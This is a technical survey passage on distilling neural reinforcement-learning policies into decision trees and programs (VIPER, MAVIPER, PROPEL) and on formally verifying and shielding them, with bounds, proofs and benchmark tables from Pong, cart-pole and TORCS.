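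Some teachers, such as networks trained with policy-gradient methods, output a probability for each action instead of $Q$ values. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace $Q$ with the logarithm of the probability. If the network gives one action 98 percent and two others 1 percent each, the weight is ln(98/1), or about 4.6. With 40, 30 and 30 percent, it is ln(40/30), or about 0.3. The weight then measures how unevenly the network spreads probability across actions, which doesn't necessarily match how much reward a mistake would lose. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) describes a similar workaround for a teacher trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient method. It uses the gap between the network's two highest action scores.

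### The guarantee, and why it does not cover trees

Bastani and colleagues proved a bound for Q-DAgger that improves on DAgger's. If $R$ is the return, $\pi^*$ the teacher and $\hat\pi$ the best policy from all the rounds, the two bounds are

$$\text{DAgger:}\quad R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) \le u\,T\,\epsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$$

$$\text{Q-DAgger:}\quad R(\pi^*) - R(\hat\pi) \le T\,\epsilon_w + \tilde{O}(1)$$

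$T$ is the number of steps, and $u$ is again the largest loss that one wrong action can cause in any state. Both error terms are averages over all the states visited in training, computed for the best single policy in the allowed class. In DAgger's bound, $\epsilon$ is that policy's unweighted error rate, whereas $\epsilon_w$ multiplies each error by the weight of its state. The last term grows at most logarithmically.

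In an episode of 100 steps worth one point each, where the worst mistake loses all 100 points, $u$ is 100. If the best policy errs in 1 percent of states, DAgger's bound allows a loss of 100 × 100 × 0.01 = 100 points, which is every point in the episode, so it guarantees nothing. If all those errors fall in states with a weight of 1 or less, $\epsilon_w$ is at most 0.01 and Q-DAgger's bound is at most 1 point. If they all fall in states with a weight of 100, $\epsilon_w$ is 1 and both bounds allow a loss of 100 points. Q-DAgger's improvement on DAgger's bound therefore depends on the policy choosing correctly in the critical states.

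The bound also requires many rounds. Their number grows with the square of $T$ times the square of the largest weighted loss. In this example, that product is about 100 million before constants and logarithms, far more than the 80 rounds used.

More importantly, the proof does not apply to VIPER's trees, so the evidence for VIPER is experimental. The proof relies on a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Such learners exist when the loss is convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where the search could get stuck. The loss for trees is not convex, since a small change in a threshold can send a whole group of states to a different action or change nothing. CART also chooses its splits one at a time without reconsidering them, so it may miss the best tree even for a fixed set of data. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge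 this and describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

### Tree sizes and returns

They extracted trees for four tasks. A node is either a question or an action at the end of a path.

| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| Simplified Pong for one player | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

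In the first three tasks, the tree matched a network that performed perfectly. The cart-pole tree checks a single condition to choose between pushing left and pushing right. This makes cart-pole not a hard test, although fitted Q iteration, the older tree method of Ernst and colleagues, reached only 104.3 on it after 200,000 rollouts.

Pong is more informative. The teacher was a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action from images of the screen. The tree instead received seven numbers that describe the motion of the ball and the paddle. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a tree can play from images, since someone first has to turn the images into meaningful numbers. The score is the number of points won minus the number lost, with a maximum of 21. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of many depths and noted the smallest that reached each score:

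| Score | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

To play perfectly, DAgger needed a tree ten times as large as VIPER's. "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" suggests that this is because VIPER concentrates on critical states. Raising VIPER's score from 20 points to a perfect 21 takes six times as many nodes, so a designer who can accept a slightly imperfect player gets a much smaller tree.

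Even so, a tree with 769 nodes has 384 questions and 385 leaves. It is probably this large partly because each question compares a single number with a constant. Checking whether the ball is higher than the paddle involves two numbers. A tree can approximate this check by using seven questions to sort the ball's height into eight bands, then asking one question about the paddle in each band. That takes 15 questions in total, and the answer can still be wrong when the two heights differ by less than a sixteenth of the screen. In a language with subtraction, such as the one Verma and colleagues used, a single condition is enough.

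The half-cheetah tree lost only 4 percent of the network's return, but it had almost 10,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, found a much larger gap with a stronger teacher network. They limited their trees to 1,024 leaves, or about 2,000 nodes, and their half-cheetah tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898, a loss of 44 percent. They trained it on states from the teacher's own rollouts, without VIPER's weights, so the smaller tree, the simpler training and the stronger teacher may all have contributed to the larger gap. In Swimmer, an easier simulated robot task, the tree and the network both scored 355.

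### Later tests of the weights

The tenfold saving in Pong comes from one game and one teacher, and later comparisons are mixed. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared VIPER with a version of DAgger on small trees. On a longer version of cart-pole, where 500 is a perfect score, trees with up to eight questions in a row scored 480 with VIPER and 476 with DAgger. This small difference is consistent with another 2024 paper they cite, which found that VIPER's sampling did no better than DAgger for trees small enough to interpret. They also mention a published VIPER score of only 367 on the same task, so results vary considerably with the setup.

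*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger comparison of about 40,000 policies, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. Q-DAgger did best on Atari games in which the agent receives a list of objects instead of an image. But only about 400 of the policies were for these games, and the result is an average over all the kinds of policy, not just trees. Kohler and colleagues did not use Q-DAgger for simulated robots. Computing its weight requires finding the worst action in each state, which is easy with three moves but not with all possible combinations of motor forces.

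Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, objected that VIPER treats all wrong actions in a state alike. In the paddle example, when the ball is about to land on the left, staying still loses 5 points and moving right loses 8, but VIPER counts both as 8. Their method, Dpic, builds the tree using how much each action loses. Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, some version of Dpic scored highest in 15 of 18 settings. The comparison favored Dpic because it tested four versions of Dpic against only one of VIPER, and that one learned only from the teacher's rollouts.

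In their Pong experiment, small trees trained only on the teacher's rollouts scored -7.6 with VIPER and 21.0 with Dpic. Standard VIPER, which collects new rollouts with each tree, did about as well as Dpic. Most of VIPER's strength in that experiment therefore came from the new rollouts, which DAgger also uses.

### What a copied tree cannot do

VIPER's training loss is lowest when the tree copies the teacher exactly, so training doesn't push the tree to outperform the teacher. The tree will probably also learn any mistakes the teacher makes repeatedly. But a simpler policy can turn out better by accident. In a moon-landing game, Ringer and Tokic's tree scored 233 while its teacher scored 149, and they suspect that the teacher had overfitted.

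Imitating a good teacher can also produce a poor small tree. In *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) observe that VIPER's trees perform poorly when no tree can approximate the teacher well. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, show how this happens in a gridworld with slippery ice and holes. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER used some of the tree's eight leaves to copy its moves there. But the tree almost never got that far, and it had too few remaining leaves to avoid the holes on the left. On a scale where random moves score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, it scored 0.19, compared with 0.68 for a tree of the same size optimized directly for return.

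A tree also has no internal state. This is not a problem in Pong, because the seven numbers include speeds. But a Karel robot might have to walk down a corridor, leaving the markers alone on the way out and collecting them on the way back. In the middle of the corridor, its five perceptions are the same in both directions, so a tree has to treat the markers the same way both times. A program with two loops, one after the other, solves the task easily. This is why Trivedi and colleagues later compared programs with loops against VIPER.

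### MAVIPER: trees for teams

Copying a teacher gets harder when several agents have to work together. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to this setting with two algorithms. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains each agent's tree separately while neural networks control all the other agents. Each tree therefore learns to play with excellent teammates. When the whole team switches to trees, its teammates make mistakes it never encountered in training.

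MAVIPER trains the trees together and makes three changes:

1. All agents use their latest trees during the rollouts, so the data include the team's combined mistakes.
2. The weight of a situation no longer assumes that the other agents act perfectly. If $x$ stands for everything the agents observe, $a_i$ for the action of agent $i$ and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of the others, the weight for agent $i$ is

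$$w_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}}\left[Q_i(x,\pi_i^*(x),a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i} Q_i(x,a_i,a_{-i})\right]$$

3. The trees grow in turns, one level at a time. Before each new split, the algorithm predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded situation. It then drops situations in which too few agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct move is of little use if its teammates get theirs wrong.

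In the second change, MAVIPER averages over the other agents' possible actions. In games with opponents, it averages only over the actions of agents outside the team.

Milani and colleagues tested trees at most six questions deep in three simple two-dimensional games. Coordination matters most in physical deception, where two defenders have to cover two targets and keep an adversary from learning which one is real. With trees at most four questions deep, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77 percent of episodes on average against a range of adversaries, compared with 33 percent for IVIPER and 89 percent for the neural networks. In the trees, MAVIPER's two defenders usually based their decisions on different targets, whereas both of IVIPER's concentrated on the real one. That may explain IVIPER's lower success rate, because it left the other target uncovered and could show the adversary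 which one was real.

MAVIPER's advantage over IVIPER was smaller in a predator-prey chase, where it was clearly better in only two settings. When one agent on a team used a tree and the rest used networks, the two algorithms often performed similarly.

Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, retested both algorithms alongside a successor, HYDRAVIPER, which weights situations by their importance to the whole team but then trains each tree separately rather than growing them in turns. The trees again had at most four questions in a row. Lower numbers are better in this table. The first row shows the penalty in a game where three agents must cover three targets, and the others show queue lengths at simulated traffic lights in two German cities.

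| Task | Networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 |
| Cologne, 3 intersections | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 |
| Ingolstadt, 7 intersections | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 |

MAVIPER still outperformed IVIPER in cooperative navigation but had the longest average queues in both cities, although its margins of error overlap with IVIPER's. In cooperative navigation, it took almost six hours to train, against 41 minutes for IVIPER and under four minutes for HYDRAVIPER, which performed just as well. Growing the trees in turns, the part of MAVIPER that takes the most computation, therefore seems unnecessary when the weights already reflect what matters to the team. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees outperformed the networks they were trained to imitate by more than the margin of error.

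## From 2018: proving that a policy behaves safely

Testing shows how a policy behaves only in the situations that someone tried, while formal verification covers every situation in a stated range, including rare ones that tests miss. Bastani and colleagues used VIPER's trees to prove several properties that were very hard to prove for neural networks at the time.

### What a proof needs

A proof about a policy needs a precise property and a range of inputs. If the property concerns the consequences of actions, such as whether a car stays on the road, the proof also needs a model of the environment: equations that give the next state for every state and action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification checks individual decisions, such as whether a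 robot ever drives forward with an obstacle directly ahead. Multi-step verification follows the policy and its environment together over time, which is more informative but much harder.

Many of the proofs rely on an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, the type of constraint solver also used to fit constants in the small NDPS control programs. It looks for values that make a logical formula true, where the formula may include arithmetic. To prove a property, a researcher gives the solver a formula stating that some input in a given range violates the property. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that there is no solution, the property holds for every input in the range.

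A solver can prove that the policy "go right if *x* is above 0.5, otherwise go left" goes right whenever *x* is between 0.6 and 1, because a counterexample would need an *x* of at least 0.6 and at most 0.5, which is impossible. If the range started at 0.4, the solver could return *x* = 0.45 as a counterexample.

Trees suit this method because each path through a tree is a short list of inequalities. Neural networks commonly use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Each ReLU can double the number of cases, so ten units have up to 1,024 combinations and a layer of 600 has up to about 10¹⁸⁰. Most of these can't occur, but the solver has to rule them out.

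### A paddle game that the tree cannot lose

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove that VIPER's Pong tree always wins. They worked instead with the simplified one-player game, for which VIPER had found a 31-node tree with a perfect score. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, with a paddle 8 units long at the bottom. The ball bounces off the top, the sides and the paddle without losing speed, and the game ends if the paddle misses it.

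Between bounces, the ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity, and a bounce only reverses part of the velocity. The tree's action is constant within each leaf. The possible states therefore divide into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. An SMT solver can handle such piecewise-linear rules directly.

A solver can't check infinitely many steps one by one, so Bastani and colleagues looked for an argument that repeats. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always gets back there. The ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so the trip down and up takes at most 40 steps. Once the ball is back, the same argument applies again, and the policy never loses. In symbols, the property is

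$$\left(\bigwedge_{t=1}^{40}\phi_t\right)\wedge\psi_0\ \Rightarrow\ \bigvee_{t=1}^{40}\psi_t$$

Here $\phi_t$ means that the state at step $t$ follows from the previous state under the game's rules and the tree's action, and $\psi_t$ means that the ball is in the upper half at step $t$. The large ∧ and ∨ mean "and" and "or" over all 40 steps.

The solver, Z3, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The tree had scored the maximum in all 50 test games, so testing had not revealed the fault. The original network did not fail in this situation, but Bastani and colleagues had no way to tell whether it failed in others.

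They found two repairs by studying the counterexample. One adds a test at the top of the tree that sends the problematic states to a safer action. The other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game rather than the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses. The first repair shows a practical advantage of trees, since a person could locate the faulty decision and correct it without retraining.

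### Robustness of a single decision

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues proved a robustness property, which needs no model of the game. A policy is $\epsilon$-robust at a state $s_0$ if its action stays the same when every reading changes by at most $\epsilon$.

To find the largest such $\epsilon$ for a tree, they computed how much the readings would have to change to reach each leaf with a different action. Each computation is a linear program, which minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Suppose the ball is at height 10, the paddle is at height 8 and the tree moves the paddle up. One "down" leaf requires the ball to be at 7 or below and the paddle above 9. The readings would have to change by 3 and 1, so the leaf's distance is 3, the larger of the two. If a "stay" leaf requires only that the ball be above 11, its distance is 1. If no other leaf with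 a different action is closer, errors smaller than 1 can't change the action.

For the 769-node tree, this took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five randomly chosen states. Bastani and colleagues also trained a network on the same seven inputs and analyzed it with Reluplex, a network verifier from 2017. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds at four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour, although they asked for much less precision. Larger trees also take longer to analyze. The perfect-scoring DAgger tree, ten times as large as the 769-node tree, took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

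Robustness is a weak form of safety. A policy that always moves the paddle up is perfectly robust and loses nearly every point.

### Ten steps of cart-pole, and what happens later

On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never falls. The system's equations are nonlinear, so they used a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. They also limited the proof to the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. Z3 completed it in 1.5 seconds.

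*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) showed that a policy can pass a ten-step check and still fail later. König and colleagues trained new VIPER trees for the standard cart-pole task, picked three with near-perfect returns, and added three tree policies from a method that trains trees directly. All six passed the ten-step check, but they could not verify any of the six for 200 steps, and they could verify one for only 27. They also found actual runs in which two of the VIPER trees fail before step 200. One of these trees failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have had about one chance in 8,300 of exposing the fault.

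Bastani and colleagues also studied stability, meaning that the system settles back to its goal after a small disturbance. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else nearby, and always decreasing as the system moves. The energy of a swing slowed by friction decreases in the same way.

Neither the network nor the tree trained for reward was stable, because the reward only requires the pole to stay up. Bastani and colleagues instead used a controller from classical control theory as the teacher and extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf. They proved in 3.9 seconds that the pole and cart settle from any state in which all four variables are within 0.03 of the goal, which is less than two degrees for the pole's angle if it is in radians. This proof also applies to an approximation of the cart-pole equations, though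 a more accurate one. An alternative method that checks the state space piece by piece covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the same region in ten minutes.

### Limits on the driving programs' commands

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property about the NDPS racing programs. The first is smoothness. For the Aalborg acceleration program, if the changes in engine speed over the last six readings add up to less than 0.006, two consecutive gas commands differ by less than 0.49.

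The program is short enough to check this limit by hand. The derivative term can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.293, and the proportional term by 3.97 × 0.006 = 0.024. Switching between the two branches changes the target from 0.44 to 0.40, which adds 0.161. The total is 0.478, just under the proved limit of 0.49. But that limit is almost half the range of the gas pedal, and the guarantee applies only while engine speed is nearly constant. For one of the steering programs, the corresponding limit is 0.11. A program from PROPEL, the successor to NDPS, has a similar guarantee with a limit of 0.63, which Z3 proved in half a second.

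The second kind of property is a bound on the commands that holds for all possible readings. Steering stays between -101.08 and 101.08, and acceleration between -54.53 and 53.03. These bounds are of little use in TORCS, which clips both commands to much narrower ranges.

The program's steering output reaches its limit of 101.08 only if the car is at the left edge of the track in one reading and at the right edge in the next, a fiftieth of a second later. No car can do that, but the proof has to allow for it because it contains no equations of motion. For the same reason, neither property implies that the car stays on the road.

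Verma and colleagues did not try to verify the neural teacher, whose main layers were twice as wide as those of any network Reluplex had been tested on.

### Programs as shields for networks

In these studies, verification came after training. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, made it part of the search for a program. They wanted guarantees with no time limit, so they looked for an inductive invariant: a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves once inside. They described the set with a polynomial $E$ that satisfies three conditions:

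$$E(s)>0\ \text{ for every unsafe state } s$$

$$E(s)\le 0\ \text{ for every starting state } s$$

$$E(s')\le E(s)\ \text{ whenever the program takes the system from } s \text{ to } s'$$

The system starts where $E$ is zero or negative and $E$ can never rise, so the system can't reach an unsafe state. The search works as follows:

1. Train a neural network for the task.
2. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet.
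3. Find a linear formula that imitates the network's actions, with a large penalty for entering unsafe states.
4. Look for a polynomial $E$ that proves the formula safe. If there is none, halve the region of starting states around the chosen one and return to step 3.
5. Add the formula to the program as a new branch, with its invariant as the condition, and return to step 2 until the branches cover all starting states.

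For an oscillator with position *x* and velocity *y*, the result had two branches:

```
if       20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + ... + 53.7y² - 680 <= 0   return 0.39x - 1.41y
else if  12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y + ... + 40.4y² - 619 <= 0   return 0.88x - 2.34y
else     abort
```

The proof guarantees that the program never reaches `abort` from a permitted starting state. The formulas for the actions are simple, but the conditions are hard to read. In a similar program for a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, each of the three conditions has 13 coefficients. This program is harder to understand because it was made easy for a machine to verify.

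The proof applies to the program, not to the network it imitates, so Zhu and colleagues used the program as a shield. At each step, the network proposes an action, and the model predicts the next state. If that state lies inside the invariant, the agent takes the network's action. Otherwise, it takes the program's action.

They verified a program for each of 15 control tasks and ran 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps per task. This table shows five of the harder tasks. The last two columns give the average number of steps until the system settles, so lower is better.

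| Task | Variables | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps, shielded network | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Line of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

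The shield prevented every unsafe run, and even in the last task it intervened in under 2 percent of the five million steps. The programs were slower than the shielded networks in all 15 tasks, sometimes by a factor of almost three or more, so a designer who needs both speed and a guarantee does better with a network guarded by a program than with the program alone. Imitating the network also quickly produced a safe linear program for a pendulum with tight limits on its force, which Zhu and colleagues could not find by training a program directly.

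Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, linked the program to the network less strictly. They verified trees extracted from the networks of communicating agents, then ran the original networks many times to check whether the same properties held. The results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good statistical evidence, but it doesn't rule out rare failures like those König and colleagues found in cart-pole.

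### Safety during training

A shield built after training can't prevent accidents during training, when an agent tries many bad actions. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, addressed this with a system called REVEL. Its policy combines a network $f$, a verified program $g$ and the program's invariant $\varphi$:

$$h(s)=\begin{cases} f(s) & \text{if } P^{\#}(s,f(s))\subseteq\varphi\\ g(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

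The worst-case model $P^{\#}(s,a)$ gives the set of all states that might follow action $a$ in state $s$. The network may act only if all of these states lie inside the invariant.

REVEL starts from a safe, human-written program. It trains a network to copy that program, improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning with the shield in place, and then searches for a new safe program that imitates the improved policy. The new program becomes the next shield, and the cycle repeats. REVEL only has to verify the programs, which consist of linear formulas for different regions. The best network verifiers available to Anderson and colleagues could not verify even one of their networks in half an hour.

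In eight of the ten tasks used to test REVEL, DDPG, the algorithm that trained the NDPS teacher, violated the safety condition during training, even with a penalty for violations. So did constrained policy optimization, a method designed for safe learning. In a cruise-control task, both crashed into the car ahead. REVEL's design rules out such violations in its model, and its final performance matched or exceeded DDPG's in seven tasks. Updating the shield also helped in four tasks, where REVEL clearly outperformed a version with a fixed shield.

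The main drawback is computation time. In eight of the ten tasks, finding new shields took an average of 87 percent of REVEL's training time. In the slowest task, finding shields took almost eight hours, compared with 72 minutes for training the network.

### Using failed proofs as training data

A failed proof contains information about where a policy goes wrong. Wang and Zhu (2023) used this information to train programs without a network in the final policy. Their method, VEL, calculates a region that contains all the states the program could reach, measures how far this region extends into the unsafe states, and adjusts the program's constants to reduce the overlap. One of their programs controls an oscillator:

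```
if 28.33*x1 + 4.23*x2 + 4.16 >= 0
then  6.79*x1 -  8.56*x2 + 0.35
else 11.01*x1 - 13.50*x2 + 8.71
```

The program has a single linear condition, so it is much easier to read than the oscillator program of Zhu and colleagues. Wang and Zhu say that verification speed is a major difficulty, because the method must repeat the analysis after each adjustment.

König and colleagues' VESPA does something similar for decision trees. It represents the possible states as boxes, each with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. It splits each box at the tree's thresholds into smaller boxes that each lead to one action, then uses the model to compute where these end up after one step. The calculation rounds outward, so the boxes cover every reachable state but may also include unreachable ones. VESPA can therefore prove that a tree is safe, but it may also flag a safe tree as unsafe.

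If a box enters the unsafe region, VESPA traces it back to earlier states from which the policy could still recover. Half of the new training episodes start from such states. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of verified steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for extra training without the counterexamples. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, because the verifier usually ran out of memory first. The average return also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

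Results were better on a version of MountainCar, where the car must reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. None of the original trees provably reached the top from every starting position. VESPA produced a tree that provably did so within five rounds in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 for the same training without counterexamples. The average return rose on this task.

### Do programs still have an advantage?

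Network verification has improved considerably since Reluplex. A survey by Marzari and colleagues covers its successor, Marabou, and newer tools such as α,β-CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines to compute limits on the network's outputs quickly. If these limits are too loose to give an answer, it splits the problem into smaller cases. In the survey's comparison, tools of this type handled large numbers of robustness checks on networks for cart-pole, a moon-landing game and aircraft control, and scaled better than exact solvers.

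The Reluplex times from 2018 are therefore out of date as evidence that networks can't be verified. For checking the robustness of single decisions, trees have probably lost much of their advantage over small networks, but the survey covers only neural policies, so it doesn't show how much remains. Harder questions about single decisions can still take a long time to answer. Finding every unsafe input of one collision-avoidance network exactly took 6,352 seconds, although an approximate method found 91 percent of the unsafe region in 13 seconds.

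Programs and trees still have a clearer advantage in proofs that cover many steps. Marzari and colleagues describe scale as the main obstacle to multi-step proofs about networks, and there is no standard benchmark for comparing methods. König and colleagues' proofs for MountainCar cover all starting positions, and they report that earlier proofs, including one for neural controllers, covered only 15 to 30 percent. But a verifier must still track everything that could happen, and their cart-pole results show that even a small tree with four inputs can exhaust its memory in fewer than 200 steps.

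### A proof is only as good as its model

Bastani and colleagues' ten-step proof uses a linear approximation of cart-pole and does not account for the approximation error, so strictly speaking it does not apply to the nonlinear system. Anderson and colleagues enclosed the nonlinear parts of their equations between upper and lower bounds. If those bounds are correct, the proof also covers the original equations. But they had to construct these bounded models by hand for each task, and looser bounds make a proof harder to find.

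Zhu and colleagues' proofs could account for disturbances of limited size, such as the unknown curvature of a road, but a disturbance outside the assumed range invalidates the guarantee. Similarly, in the paddle game, if the ball could speed up after a bounce, it might exceed the speeds covered by the proof, and the tree might miss it. Most of these proofs also assume that the policy receives correct readings. If a camera system measures the ball's position incorrectly, a verified policy could lose.

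The property being proved can be wrong or incomplete. A cruise controller that never hits the car ahead might still brake so hard that the car behind hits it. Anderson and colleagues warn that people inexperienced in writing such specifications may feel safer than they should. Checking a model and a specification against a real machine takes measurements and physical tests, but Bastani, Zhu, Anderson, König and their colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation.

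## From 2019: closing the gap between the program and its neural teacher

Most of the programs and trees described so far imitate a neural network, and many of them earn less than the network does. That lost return is the imitation gap, which some papers call the distillation gap. Let $R$ be the return, $\pi_N$ the neural teacher, $\hat\pi$ the program that imitation produces, and $\pi^*$ the best program in the language. The gap then has two parts:

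$$R(\pi_N)-R(\hat\pi)=\big[R(\pi_N)-R(\pi^*)\big]+\big[R(\pi^*)-R(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the return lost to the limits of the language, and only a richer language can reduce it. The second is the return lost by searching for a program that copies the teacher well instead of one that earns a high return. In Vos and Verwer's slippery-ice gridworld, for example, the teacher scored 1, the tree optimized for return scored 0.68, and VIPER's tree scored 0.19. Imitation therefore accounts for at least 0.49 of the total gap of 0.81, and possibly more, since a better tree of that size may exist.

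Researchers have tried to reduce the second part either by keeping the teacher close to what a program can express or by doing without a teacher.

### PROPEL: a teacher that stays near the program

In 2019, Verma and colleagues introduced PROPEL, which stands for "imitation-projected programmatic reinforcement learning". It alternates between improving a policy with a neural network and turning the result back into a program:

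1. Start with a program $\pi$, such as a simple hand-written controller.
2. Train a network $f$ that corrects the program. The combined policy is $h(s)=\pi(s)+\lambda f(s)$, where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the correction small. The program stays fixed while DDPG, the algorithm that also trained the NDPS teacher, adjusts the network.
3. Use $h$ as the teacher and fit a new program to its actions with DAgger.
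4. Make the new program the current one and return to step 2.

If the current program turns the wheel by 0.10 in a bend and the network adds 0.04, the next program has to turn it by 0.14, which may take only a small change to one constant. A network trained from scratch might steer as jerkily as the NDPS teacher, and a PID controller can't copy that steering. NDPS and VIPER amount to a single pass through step 3 with a fixed teacher.

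One of PROPEL's acceleration programs for the TORCS racing simulator looks like this, with the target followed by the proportional, integral and derivative constants:

```
if   TrackPos < 0.011 and TrackPos > -0.011
then PID(RPM, target 0.45, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39)
else PID(RPM, target 0.39, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39)
```

This program has the same form as the NDPS program for Aalborg. The strip that counts as the center of the track is eleven times as wide, about 11 centimeters on a ten-meter track, and the two engine-speed targets are farther apart.

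### The link to mirror descent

Most programs have no useful gradient with respect to their own structure. Verma and colleagues get around this by treating a policy as a function from states to actions, and therefore as a point in a large space that contains programs, networks and sums of the two. The cost $J$ of a policy (its expected discounted total cost, so lower is better) can have a gradient in that space even at a point that is a decision tree. If $\Pi$ is the set of programs and $\eta$ the step size, gradient descent restricted to programs alternates between two steps:

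$$h_t=\pi_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla J(\pi_{t-1}),\qquad \pi_t=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert \pi-h_t\rVert^2$$

The gradient step leaves the set of programs, and the projection returns to the nearest program. Mirror descent generalizes this method to other measures of distance. PROPEL approximates both steps, replacing the gradient step with the trained correction and the exact projection with imitation.

Verma and colleagues proved a bound on the expected regret, which is how much worse the programs are on average than the best program $\pi^*$ in the language:

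$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(\pi_t)\right]-J(\pi^*)=O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T+\epsilon}+\beta\right)$$

- $T$ is the number of rounds. More rounds reduce the bound, but only until $1/T$ is small compared with $\epsilon$.
- $\epsilon$ limits the projection error, the distance between the program that imitation finds and the program that is truly nearest. With $\epsilon=0.01$, going from 10 rounds to 100 lowers the square root from 0.33 to 0.14, and no number of rounds brings it below 0.10.
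- $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the gradient estimates. In the worst case, $\sigma$ can grow exponentially with the length of the task.
- $\beta$ limits their bias, meaning their average error in one direction. It adds a fixed amount that more rounds don't remove.

Projection errors and bias do not build up from round to round. A smaller $\lambda$ also helps with noise because the first term shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$, but it adds a bias that grows with $\lambda^2$.

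The bound concerns only the second part of the imitation gap, since it compares PROPEL with the best program, not with a network. It also applies only to the average of all the programs PROPEL produces, whereas PROPEL returns the last one.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that $J$ is convex over the policy space. Under this assumption, a policy whose action is always the average of two others' actions must have a cost no higher than the average of their costs. Many control tasks violate this. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but averaging the two steering commands takes it into the obstacle. The proof also needs a convex set of programs. Verma and colleagues note that random mixtures of programs would form a convex set, but PROPEL outputs a single program. The theory therefore identifies which errors matter without guaranteeing that the program will drive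 well.

### Five tracks and 25 seeds

They tested two versions of PROPEL in TORCS, one with programs like those of NDPS and one with regression trees, which output numbers such as steering angles. The table gives the best lap time in a three-lap race, in seconds, as the median over 25 random seeds. The number of runs that crashed is in parentheses, and an entry of "Crash" means that more than half of the runs failed to complete a lap.

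| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.92 (0) | 322.59 (0) | 244.19 (0) | 340.29 (0) | 402.89 (0) |
| Neural network (DDPG) | 78.82 (6) | 89.71 (7) | 101.06 (10) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
| NDPS | 108.25 (6) | 126.80 (7) | 163.25 (10) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
| VIPER | 83.60 (6) | 87.53 (7) | 110.57 (10) | crash (17) | crash (23) |
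| PROPEL, programs | 93.67 (1) | 119.17 (1) | 147.28 (3) | 124.58 (4) | 256.59 (4) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.33 (1) | 79.39 (1) | 109.83 (4) | 118.80 (6) | 236.01 (9) |

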